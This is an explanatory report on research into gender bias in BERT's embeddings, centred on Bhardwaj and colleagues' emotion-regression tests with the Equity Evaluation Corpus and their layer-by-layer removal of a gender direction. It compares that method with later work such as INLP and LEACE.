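# Rishabh Bhardwaj's research on gender bias in BERT

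## BERT, word embeddings and the question the paper asked

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and many text-processing systems use it as a component. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) asked whether these systems give different scores to sentences that are identical except for the gender of the person described. They trained five small networks on BERT's output, each to rate the joy, fear, sadness, anger or overall sentiment in a tweet, and all five scored such sentences differently. When they removed a single "gender direction" from each layer of BERT, most of the gaps shrank, and the networks rated tweets about as accurately as before.

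Rishabh Bhardwaj, the first author, was then a new PhD student under Soujanya Poria at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The doctorate ran from 2020 to 2025, and Bhardwaj later founded Walled AI, which works on AI safety. Under the name Rishabh Bhardwaj, the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, lists a 2019 paper on predicting Twitter users' occupations, then several years of work on interpreting language models and adapting them efficiently to new tasks, and safety papers from 2024.

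Bhardwaj and colleagues posted the gender-bias paper as a preprint in September 2020. The peer-reviewed version came out in July 2021 in *Cognitive Computation* (volume 13, issue 4, pages 1008 to 1018). Its abstract still covers only BERT and the same five tasks, but its reference list adds RoBERTa and XLNet, two successors of BERT, and newer methods for probing what a model's vectors encode. The two versions may differ in some details, and this report quotes the preprint's numbers.

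### Gender as a direction

A language model does arithmetic, so it needs words in numerical form. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word or a sentence. Older systems used static embeddings, in which each word has one vector that a program looks up. A well-known set called word2vec, trained on Google News articles, has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. The training uses only which words occur near each other, yet words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning.

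Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", as one would hope, but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They had a program generate 150 analogies from the pair "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers whether each one reflected a gender stereotype. For 29 of the analogies, at least five workers said it did.

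Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a different result from subtracting "man" from "woman" or "father" from "mother", even though each pair differs in gender. The results differ because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and any finite body of text adds noise. To find what the differences have in common, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed them for ten such pairs and ran principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than the top direction does among ten random vectors. They called it g and treated it as the gender direction.

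Given g, one can measure a word's bias as the cosine between its vector and g, which is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line. Across 327 occupation words, the cosine's average absolute value was 0.08. That is modest, since two random directions in 300 dimensions average about 0.05, but Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The ordering of the words is more persuasive. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" are at the female extreme, "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" are at the male one, and positions along the line correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' judgements of how stereotyped each job is.

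Removing gender from a word vector uses the same geometry. Any word vector w is the sum of a part along the gender direction, (w · g)g, and a remainder, w − (w · g)g. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the remainder. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", could keep their gender component. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to apply the same idea, finding a direction and subtracting it, to BERT, where words don't have fixed vectors.

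### BERT and its sentence vector

A static embedding gives "bank" the same numbers whether the word refers to the side of a river or a place that cashes cheques. BERT addresses this weakness by computing contextual embeddings, which depend on the rest of the sentence. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two sizes of the model in *BERT*, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used the smaller one, BERT-base. It has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

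BERT first splits a sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts with a vector of 768 numbers, called layer 0, which depends on the token and its position but not on its neighbours. Twelve layers follow. Each layer computes a new 768-number vector for every token, using information from the vectors of all the other tokens to its left and right. Each token therefore has thirteen vectors by the end.

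Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks. In one, the training program picked 15 percent of the tokens, hid most of them, and had BERT predict the originals. In the other, BERT predicted whether the second of two passages had followed the first in the source text. Nobody labelled the text for gender or emotion, so whatever BERT associates with "she" presumably comes from how those books and articles use the word.

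BERT also adds a token that doesn't represent a word, called CLS (short for "classification"), to the start of every input. This token takes in information from every other token at every layer, so its vector can serve as a summary of the whole sentence, and Devlin and colleagues used it that way.

Suppose a company wants to score the anger in tweets, which is a downstream task for BERT. It runs each tweet through BERT, takes the 768 numbers BERT produces for the CLS token, and trains a small network, called a regressor, to turn them into a score between 0 and 1, using tweets that people have already rated. The company can also adjust BERT's own parameters during training, which is called fine-tuning, or it can leave BERT frozen and train only the regressor. Bhardwaj and colleagues left BERT frozen because they reasoned that a shallow network on top of an unchanged BERT would add little bias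 of its own.

Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that, without fine-tuning, the CLS vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation", because the original training shaped it for the exercise with the two passages. The warning looks too strong here. With the final layer's vectors, the five regressors' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.58 and 0.67, so the frozen vector holds a good deal of information about emotion.

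*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast alternatives to large language models, describes the CLS token as a bottleneck, however, because it discards useful information from other tokens and from the middle layers. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) draws on several layers and tokens for much the same reason. A gender gap measured at the CLS token may therefore differ when measured another way. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' own results, the joy regressor scored the male version higher in most sentence pairs about joy when it used vectors from layer 12, but the female version higher in most pairs when it used vectors from layer 11.

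### Why context makes the direction harder to find

Static embeddings give each word a single vector, so "she" and "he" can be compared with one subtraction. BERT instead produces thirteen vectors for a word in every sentence that contains it. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors of the same word across different sentences in three models, including BERT. The vectors were less alike in the upper layers than in the lower ones. In every layer, the best single fixed vector for a word explained, on average, less than 5 percent of the variation in its contextual vectors. Even "the" and "of", which have few distinct meanings, were among the words that varied most.

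None of this rules out a gender direction. The vectors for "she" and "he" could both change a lot from sentence to sentence and still differ from each other in a constant way, if the surrounding words shift both vectors together. Bhardwaj and colleagues hypothesized that each layer of BERT has a small set of directions that encode gender and are the same in every context. To look for them, they compared two texts that were identical except for their gendered words, so that most of the effect of context would cancel when they subtracted one set of vectors from the other.

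### What others had found by 2020

Much of the early work on bias in contextual embeddings concerned ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT with a different kind of network. In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) said they chose ELMo because it gives a vector for each whole word, while BERT may split a word into pieces.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, counted 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones in ELMo's training text. They then swapped the gender in 400 sentences containing a gendered word and measured how the vectors of occupation words changed. The changes had two main directions, whereas the static embeddings studied by Bolukbasi and colleagues had one. The larger seemed to correspond to the gender of the surrounding sentence, and the smaller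 to the stereotype attached to the occupation. This suggested that removing a single direction might not be enough to remove gender from the embeddings.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for the bias in a practical task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. On the harder of their two sets of test sentences, a system using ELMo scored 79.1 out of 100 when the right answer fitted an occupational stereotype and 49.5 when it went against one. This gap of 29.6 points was slightly wider than the 26.6-point gap for a system that used only static embeddings. On the easier set, where grammar is enough to identify the answer, ELMo narrowed the gap.

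Basta and colleagues got mixed results as well. They sampled random sentences for each gendered word, swapped the gender, and found a leading direction, though it was less dominant than in static embeddings. The average cosine between occupation words and that direction was 0.03, compared with the 0.08 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported. This probably overstates the improvement, because ELMo's vectors normally have more than 300 dimensions, and chance cosines shrink as dimensions increase. But a classifier could tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones with about 86 percent accuracy, and occupations with the same stereotype clustered together more strongly than in static embeddings. Basta and colleagues concluded that they could not say clearly whether context increases or reduces the bias.

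Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) had already tested BERT itself for bias in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They first applied an older test based on cosine similarity and found no statistically significant bias. They then designed a test around filling in blanks, the task BERT is trained on. They gave the model a sentence with a blank in front of "is a programmer" and noted the probability it assigned to "he". Next they blanked out "programmer" as well, to measure how likely "he" is in such a sentence when no occupation is given. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second measures how much "programmer" raises the probability of "he", and the difference between that figure and the one for "she" is the bias score. With this method they found significant associations in every category they tried, including men with careers and women with family.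 The same model can therefore appear biased or unbiased depending on the test.

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite this work as a template method for quantifying bias, then state that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to identify gender bias in BERT through its effect on downstream tasks. As worded, the claim is hard to sustain, because Kurita and colleagues had also reported a result on a downstream task more than a year before the preprint. They trained a small network on BERT's embeddings to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, or whether it refers to neither. The network gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9 percent for female pronouns and 11.5 percent for male ones, even though "neither" was slightly more common for male pronouns in the training data.

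The preprint does not cite a closer precedent, *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?* (2019). In it, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether film reviews are positive, then tested it on 800 plain sentences such as "this girl is a pilot" and "this boy is a pilot". The average probability of a positive verdict was 0.040 lower for the female versions, a statistically significant difference. Two simpler models with the same training data favoured the female versions, so Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suspected that BERT's bias came from its original training. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of how BERT handles gender cues, mentions a 2020 project that, like the preprint, computed a separate gender direction for each layer, using a method called DensRay.

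A narrower claim still holds. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi had fine-tuned BERT, so the gap they measured combines what the model already contained with what the film reviews added. Neither they nor Kurita and colleagues removed anything from the model to see whether the gap would close. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept BERT frozen, scored emotions on a graded scale using an existing set of paired test sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and repeated the test after removing the gender directions.

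## How the paper measured gender bias

Bhardwaj and colleagues first trained regressors to rate the emotion in tweets, then used the regressors to rate made-up sentences in female and male versions. The training task is unrelated to gender, so a difference between the ratings of the two versions has to come from BERT's vectors, the tweets, or chance in the training.

### Training on tweets

The tweets came from SemEval-2018 Task 1, "Affect in Tweets", a public competition to build systems that rate how strongly a tweet expresses an emotion. The organisers supplied tweets with human ratings from 0 to 1, in separate sets for joy, fear, sadness, anger and valence (overall sentiment, with higher scores when the writer seems to be in a more positive state of mind).

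For each of the five tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one regressor on CLS vectors from BERT's layer 12 and another on CLS vectors from layer 11. Each regressor feeds the vector to 200 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. A second set of weights combines the 200 outputs into a single score. Training adjusts both sets of weights, but not BERT's own, in batches of 200 tweets to shrink the squared difference between the score and the human rating.

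### The test sentences

The second stage uses the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), a set of 8,640 short English sentences made from eleven templates. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built it to check the entries in that same competition, and describe it in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. Seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and the other four are neutral, as in "I saw my aunt in the market". Bhardwaj and colleagues used only the seven emotional templates, which account for 8,400 of the sentences.

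Each template has a slot for a person, with 60 possible fillers. Twenty are noun phrases in matched pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my sister" and "my brother". The other 40 are first names, 20 female and 20 male, with each group split evenly between names common among African Americans and names common among European Americans. The emotion slot takes 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, chosen from a thesaurus to vary in strength. The anger words, for example, range from "annoyed" to "enraged".

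The test only checks whether "my sister feels furious" and "my brother feels furious" get the same anger score. Nobody has rated these sentences, and there is no correct score for either.

If the anger regressor scored a sentence about a sister 0.70 and the same sentence about a brother 0.73 (invented scores), the pair would count as having a higher male score, by 0.03. The ten matched pairs of noun phrases give ten such sentence pairs for each combination of template and emotion word. First names aren't matched, so the average score for the 20 female names and the average for the 20 male names form an eleventh pair. With seven templates, 20 emotion words and 11 pairs per combination, there are 1,540 pairs, or 385 for each emotion. The paper tests each emotion regressor only on the 385 pairs for its own emotion, and the sentiment regressor on all 1,540.

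Bhardwaj and colleagues then count how many pairs have the higher score on the female side and how many on the male side, and average the score gap (Δ) separately for each group. For example, if four pairs had female-minus-male differences of −0.03, −0.05, −0.01 and +0.02, the male side would be higher in three pairs, with an average gap of 0.03, and the female side would be higher in one, with a gap of 0.02.

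The counts are a better guide than the gap to whether a regressor consistently favours one gender. Positive and negative differences are averaged separately, so they never cancel, and a regressor whose scores varied widely at random would have large gaps in both directions. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results on the four emotion tasks, for example, the systems with no statistically significant lean towards either gender had the largest average gaps, 0.040 to 0.049, while the systems that did lean had gaps of 0.008 to 0.025.

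### What unmodified BERT produced

The table gives the results before any attempt to remove gender from the model. Each cell first gives the figure for pairs with a higher female score. The sentiment regressor's gaps are ranges because Bhardwaj and colleagues report them separately for the four kinds of emotion word.

| Regressor | Layer 12: pairs (women higher / men higher) | Layer 12: score gaps | Layer 11: pairs (women higher / men higher) | Layer 11: score gaps |
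|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92 / 291 | 0.040 / 0.040 | 310 / 74 | 0.044 / 0.015 |
| Fear | 177 / 204 | 0.020 / 0.024 | 223 / 160 | 0.026 / 0.024 |
| Sadness | 339 / 44 | 0.038 / 0.014 | 281 / 99 | 0.028 / 0.013 |
| Anger | 18 / 366 | 0.007 / 0.032 | 31 / 352 | 0.012 / 0.041 |
| Sentiment | 399 / 1,130 | 0.022–0.035 / 0.020–0.038 | 1,215 / 294 | 0.019–0.036 / 0.009–0.012 |

Anger and sadness showed the clearest gender differences. With layer 12 vectors, the anger regressor scored the male version higher in 366 of 385 pairs, and the sadness regressor scored the female version higher in 339. Both leaned the same way at layer 11. Fear was close to even at layer 12. Exact ties were rare throughout.

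The gaps for the four emotion regressors at layer 12 range from about 0.007 to 0.040, extending both below and above the average gaps found in 2018. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 competition entries from 50 teams that year, and the average gaps for each task were between 0.014 and 0.027. About three quarters of the entries on the emotion tasks leaned significantly towards one gender, as did 31 of the 36 on sentiment, so a system trained on these tweets could already be expected to fail the test. The directions of the gaps don't match especially well. In 2018, 21 anger systems gave women higher scores and 13 gave men higher scores, whereas the BERT regressor leaned heavily towards men.

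A gap of 0.03 is 3 percent of the scale, and whether it matters depends on the use. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention a customer-support system that answers an angry man before an equally angry woman. If such a system sorted calls by anger score, even a small gap could decide who is answered first when two callers would otherwise score the same. The gap would probably not be noticeable in a chart of average public mood.

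The preprint says that the layer 12 sentiment regressor leans towards women, but its own table shows men scoring higher in 1,130 of the 1,540 pairs. Weighting the gaps by the counts also puts men ahead, by about 0.012 on average. The preprint's statement may come from comparing the gaps without the counts, since the female-side gap is larger for three of the four kinds of emotion word.

The other problem is the p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues used paired t-tests, and for the emotion regressors at layer 12 they report a p-value of 0.05 or below only for anger. For joy, fear and sadness they report only that it is 0.20 or below, which would not count as a finding by the usual standard. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had run 438 tests and, to avoid false alarms, required a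 p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

These p-values are hard to reconcile with the counts. If each pair were a fair coin toss, a split of 339 to 44 would be about 15 standard deviations from even, and a paired t-test on the same 385 differences should give a p-value far below 0.20. The 0.20 may be a loose ceiling for the group, set by fear, the weakest of the three, but that wouldn't explain the results at layer 11. There, fear has the most even split of the four emotion regressors but the strongest reported p-value, 0.01 or below, while anger, with men higher in 352 pairs, is reported only as 0.20 or below. The preprint doesn't explain this. The counts are easier to interpret, though they overstate the evidence somewhat, because the 385 pairs reuse the same eleven comparisons of people 35 times.

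### Whether BERT is the cause

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the differences to BERT because the regressors are so simple, but this is only partly right. BERT must produce different vectors for the "sister" and "brother" sentences, since no regressor could score identical vectors differently. But the regressor's weights, which are learned from the tweets, determine whether that difference raises the anger score, lowers it or has no effect. With 768 inputs and 200 hidden units, each regressor has about 154,000 weights.

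The tweets themselves are a plausible source of bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a baseline system that used no embeddings, only the individual words in the training tweets. It tended to score men higher on anger, fear and sadness, and women higher on sentiment, so the tweets must contain some association between gendered words and emotion ratings. The BERT anger regressors, which gave the most lopsided result at both layers, also tended to score men higher, so the tweets could explain at least part of the paper's clearest finding. For sadness, the baseline tended to score men higher, but the BERT regressors tended to score women higher at both layers. The words in the tweets can't easily account for that difference, so the sadness result is better evidence of bias in BERT itself.

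The joy, fear and sentiment regressors each reverse the direction of their gender bias between the two layers, even though BERT, the tweets and the test sentences stayed the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues take this to mean that the bias depends on the layer, which may be right. However, a network of this kind normally starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can produce different results, and the preprint reports no repeated runs. Training each regressor ten times to check whether the direction held would have taken little compute. Without that check, the reversals could be due to variation between training runs.

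The argument requires an experiment that varies the pretrained model and the training data separately. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) did this by fine-tuning seven pretrained models, including BERT and its relatives, to predict whether a film review is positive. They trained each model on the original reviews, on the reviews with gendered words deleted, and on a set containing a female and a male version of every review. They repeated this with three lists of gendered words, ranging from five pairs of pronouns to 341 pairs of terms, which makes 63 classifiers. To measure bias, they made two versions of each test review, one with all its gendered words female and one with them all male, and compared the classifier's scores for the two.

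Of the 63 classifiers, 57 had a statistically significant bias, 41 in favor of the male versions and 16 in favor of the female ones. Deleting gendered words from the training reviews had little effect. Biases were about half the size of BERT's with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and about twice the size with ALBERT, another variant. Within each family, larger models had larger biases. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias comes more from the pretrained models than from the task data.

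That supports Bhardwaj and colleagues, with some reservations. Deleting "she" and "actress" from a review leaves the names and the plot, which also indicate gender. The third treatment, which used both versions of every review, did have an effect in some cases. It cut the average lean of RoBERTa's base version from between 0.0016 and 0.0020 to 0.0002 or less, and every classifier that Jentzsch and Turan list as an exception to the significant biases was trained this way. This doesn't prove that the reviews were the source of the bias, because a classifier trained on both versions with the same label can learn to disregard gender wherever the association came from. But the task data can determine whether a bias in the pretrained model reaches the final scores. Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned their models, so their result doesn't carry over directly to a frozen BERT with a regressor on top.

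These results probably mean that BERT's vectors contain information about gender, and that the training on tweets determines how much it affects the predictions and in which direction. That would explain why nearly every regressor leans toward one gender, and why the direction is so unstable.

### The test since then

The EEC is still in use. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave all 8,640 of its sentences to four small chat models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100, without a regressor. This removes the doubt about what the regressor learned, but the wording of the request may influence the ratings.

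Three of the four models gave women slightly higher intensities, with average differences from 0.06 points (Phi-3.5 on anger) to 3.33 points (Llama 3.1 on fear). Kumar and colleagues write that all the models did so, but the fourth, TinyLlama, scored men higher on anger, fear and sadness. Much of its 3.48-point difference on anger comes from one word, "displeasing", for which it gave men an average of 67 and women 43. The researchers sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so differences of a point or less may not mean much. The largest differences are about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, similar to those of the 2018 systems and the BERT regressors.

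A newer kind of test uses richer descriptions. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, made versions with the gender swapped, and asked six models, including GPT-5-mini, to choose from 26 emotions. They compared how often the models chose each emotion for men and for women. By their own figures, the differences are slight. Only 4 of 155 comparisons have a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 8 or so that chance alone would produce, and none of the 4 are for GPT-5-mini.

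Herbert and colleagues compared totals, so their results don't establish that newer models have outgrown the problem. The main advantage of the EEC is that each sentence has its own partner, and comparing totals ignores those pairs. If a model added "anger" to 30 captions when the person became a man and dropped it from 30 others, the totals would be identical and they would find no difference, even though 60 answers had changed with the person's gender.

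The EEC is usually criticized for having sentences that are too plain and too similar. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) class it as template-based and English-only in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a survey of such test sets. They say templates give precise control over what changes between two sentences but lack the variety of natural language. Seven templates can't show how a system handles sarcasm, a long complaint or a tweet with several people in it. The reviews that Jentzsch and Turan used are closer to real text, and the average difference between versions of a review was under 0.02, smaller than many of the gaps in the BERT study. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but one gendered word plausibly counts for more in a four-word sentence than in a full review.

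Zhang and colleagues also worry that newer models may have been trained on WinoBias, another well-known set of test sentences. These models could also have been trained on the EEC, which has been freely available since 2018.

Every filler in the corpus is female or male, so neither the test nor the results for BERT show how a system treats anyone else. Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledged this and planned to add more genders, races, countries and professions. The version that Kumar and colleagues used seven years later still had the original 8,640 sentences.

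## How the paper removed gender information from BERT

To find out how BERT represents gender, Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote two sentences that are identical except that one has the female word from each of 11 pairs and the other has the male word. Nine of the pairs come from the ten that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, and the other two are "queen"/"king" and "aunt"/"uncle". The whole context in each sentence is therefore either female or male.

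### Finding one direction per layer

The researchers ran both sentences through BERT and, at each layer, subtracted the female sentence's vectors from the male sentence's, position by position. These difference vectors should mostly reflect gender, but neutral words contribute too. At layer 0, a word like "the" has the same vector in both sentences, so its difference is zero. From layer 1 on, its vector includes information from the gendered words around it, so the two versions differ.

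Principal component analysis then gives the direction along which the difference vectors vary most. The standard version first centres the data by subtracting the average vector from each one, which could remove the gender direction. If changing female to male added exactly the same vector at every position, that vector would be an ideal gender direction, but centring would leave only zeros. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't specify in the preprint whether they centred the differences, and common software does so by default. Neutral words would limit this problem if they shift less than gendered ones, because the differences would still vary along the shared direction. Neutral words do shift less at layer 0, where they don't shift at all, but this is less certain at higher layers.

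Bhardwaj and colleagues checked each direction with a measure they call gender separability. They projected gendered words onto the direction, found the cut-off that best separated female from male words in 222 training pairs, and measured how accurately it sorted 999 other words. The main direction separated the words well in every layer. In the middle layers the second direction did about as well, so they had to decide whether to remove one direction or two.

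Bhardwaj and his colleagues removed only one direction per layer, partly because removing many might damage other information in the vectors. They also found that the second directions in the middle layers resembled the main direction at layer 0, and concluded that these second directions added little. That argument is weak by itself, because principal components are at right angles to each other, so subtracting the first leaves the second unchanged, along with any gender information in it. But their algorithm removes the layer 0 direction before it reaches the middle layers, which makes the argument stronger.

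### Subtracting the directions in sequence

As with static embeddings, a direction b of length 1 is removed from a vector a by computing a − (a · b)b. For example, if a = (2, 1) and b = (0.6, 0.8), then a · b = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part along b is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The vector (5, 5) has a larger component along b, 7 instead of 2, but the same remainder. Two vectors that differ only along b become identical after the removal, so a regressor must give them the same score.

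The paper's Algorithm 1 applies this one layer at a time. It computes the layer 0 vectors of both sentences, finds the main direction of their differences, and subtracts that direction from every vector. It then feeds the resulting vectors into layer 1 and repeats the process through layer 12, which gives thirteen directions, one for each layer. BERT-De is BERT with these subtractions built in. It applies them to every token of any input, including words such as "she" and "queen", which Bolukbasi and colleagues could leave unchanged.

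Bhardwaj and colleagues work through BERT's layers in order, removing the gender direction from each layer before finding the next one. Finding all thirteen directions in the original BERT and subtracting them together would be simpler, but cleaning layer 0 changes what layer 1 receives, so a direction found in the original layer 1 may no longer be the right one. This part of the design has held up well. Almost three years later, in *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues introduced a newer way to remove a concept from a model's vectors. They also work through the layers in order, and they warn that fitting each layer independently "may fail to fully erase the target concept".

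### What changed in the scores

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained new regressors on BERT-De's vectors and repeated the test with the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The table compares the results at layer 12. The first figure in each pair is for sentence pairs in which the female version scored higher. The correlations are with human ratings of the tweets.

| Regressor | Pairs before (women higher / men higher) | Pairs after | Score gaps before | Score gaps after | Correlation before / after |
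|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92 / 291 | 197 / 177 | 0.040 / 0.040 | 0.014 / 0.014 | 0.666 / 0.660 |
| Fear | 177 / 204 | 175 / 199 | 0.020 / 0.024 | 0.015 / 0.016 | 0.581 / 0.593 |
| Sadness | 339 / 44 | 243 / 128 | 0.038 / 0.014 | 0.018 / 0.010 | 0.615 / 0.604 |
| Anger | 18 / 366 | 161 / 212 | 0.007 / 0.032 | 0.012 / 0.015 | 0.627 / 0.626 |
| Sentiment | 399 / 1,130 | 872 / 622 | 0.022–0.035 / 0.020–0.038 | 0.013–0.021 / 0.012–0.014 | 0.659 / 0.670 |

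The gender gaps in the joy scores fell by about 64 percent in both directions, and the strong skew towards men in the anger scores mostly disappeared. Accuracy on tweets barely changed. The largest loss was at layer 11, where the joy correlation fell from 0.580 to 0.557.

One of the anger gaps rose by 63.5 percent, but the overall lean towards men, with the gaps weighted by the number of pairs, fell from about 0.030 to 0.003. Before the removal, women scored higher in only 18 pairs, and by very little. Afterwards they scored higher in 161 pairs, by 0.012 on average. Five gaps also rose at layer 11, and in all six cases the gap that rose had been the smaller of the two. One would expect this if the differences had been mostly on one side of zero and were now spread around it.

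The sentiment result is less reassuring, because the bias shrank but reversed direction. The regressor had scored men higher in 1,130 of the 1,540 pairs, and afterwards it scored women higher in 872. The average gap fell from about 0.012 towards men to about 0.004 towards women. The sadness regressor still scores women higher in nearly twice as many pairs as it scores men higher.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report p-values of 0.70 or more for all the layer 12 regressors after the removal, and describe the regressors as apparently unbiased on this test. But a high p-value only means that the test did not detect a difference. To support a claim of equal treatment, they could have chosen a tolerance, say 0.005, and shown that the average difference was reliably within it. The sadness regressor's split of 243 to 128 is also hard to reconcile with such a high p-value. And the average difference can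 be near zero even when a regressor scores the two versions in individual pairs differently. The joy regressor still gave the two versions different scores in 374 of its 385 pairs, typically by 0.014.

The experiment also lacks a control. The regressors were newly trained, so retraining alone could account for some of the changes, and removing any thirteen directions might have had some effect. When Belrose and colleagues erased grammatical information from language models, they also erased randomly chosen directions for comparison, which had little or no effect. A similar test here would have taken little computation. Still, chance seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the counts moved closer to even for nearly every regressor at both layers.

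### Whether the method removes bias or hides it

A year and a half before the preprint, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that subtracting a gender direction mostly hides bias. After the subtraction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A system can therefore still learn to treat stereotypically female words as a group.

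They tested this on the static embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had cleaned, leaving out words gendered by definition. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original lean with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before cleaning. A classifier they trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original lean of 88.9 percent of 4,000 others. A second method tried to confine gender to one number in each vector during training. Its clusters matched the original lean less closely, at 85.6 percent, but the classifier was right more often, at 96.5 percent.

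Bhardwaj and colleagues cite this paper only in a list of studies that they say focused on ELMo, although its experiments were on static embeddings. They don't discuss its objection, but they did run a test that bears on it. They trained small networks, one for each layer of BERT, to tell female words from male ones using that layer's vectors. They trained each network on 222 words of each gender and tested it on the 999 words from the separability check. For comparison, they trained a baseline network on the same training words without BERT.

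The networks beat the baseline with ordinary BERT vectors. They did much worse with BERT-De vectors, falling below the baseline at the deeper layers. This is good evidence that the subtraction removed substantial information, since the networks could use any part of the vector, not just the removed direction.

The classifier test answers only part of the objection, because its test words, such as "baroness", "ballerina" and "barman", are gendered by definition. Gonen and Goldberg accept that the subtraction works well on such words. They are concerned about words like "hairdresser" and "captain", which are gendered only by stereotype, and the test doesn't include a comparable set. The classifiers' failure also doesn't prove that the gender information is gone. Each network had about 77,000 weights and fewer than 450 training words, so a better-trained one might have recovered more.

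The results for neutral words, such as "owner" and "genius", suggest that some gender information remained. When the networks wrongly gave a neutral word a gender, it was usually male. At layer 12, male accounted for 85 to 87 percent of these errors with BERT and 68 to 72 percent with BERT-De, depending on whether the network also had "neutral" as an option. The baseline's errors were split almost evenly between male and female. The subtraction therefore weakened BERT's tendency to treat neutral words as male but left much of it in place, and at layer 0 the change was only one or two percentage points.

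The emotion test avoids one weakness that Gonen and Goldberg identified, measuring bias along the same direction that was removed. But it compares "my sister" with "my brother" and doesn't compare occupations, such as nurse and mechanic. A regressor could pass the test and still rate anger differently for people in stereotypically female jobs.

### One direction or hundreds

Five months before the preprint, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which the preprint doesn't cite. INLP trains a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to predict gender. It then removes the direction the classifier used, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds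 of directions.

They also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones, using static embeddings. A linear classifier could still identify a word's gender lean with 80.7 percent accuracy after they removed ten directions based on pairs like "she" and "he", but with only 54.4 percent accuracy after they removed ten learned directions. This casts some doubt on the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose directions all come from 11 hand-picked pairs in one pair of sentences.

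Choosing the right direction to remove turned out to matter more than removing many. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues removed a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP at stopping linear classifiers from telling the groups apart, and it disturbed the rest of the space less. Belrose and colleagues then explained why by proving that no linear classifier can beat guessing if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector. Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. For a concept with two values, such as female and male, it needs to remove only one direction.

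Bhardwaj and colleagues were right that one direction per layer can be enough, at least against linear classifiers. But that direction has to be the difference between the averages, which principal component analysis doesn't necessarily find. The missing detail about centring matters because centring subtracts that difference.

Researchers have tested both INLP and LEACE on a harder task, which was to predict people's professions from BERT's CLS vectors for their online biographies. They measured bias as the difference between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession. INLP used 300 classifiers and reduced this gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. However, when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the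 cleaned vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained their regressors on cleaned vectors and still found an improvement, though emotion in tweets is probably less tied to gender than profession is.

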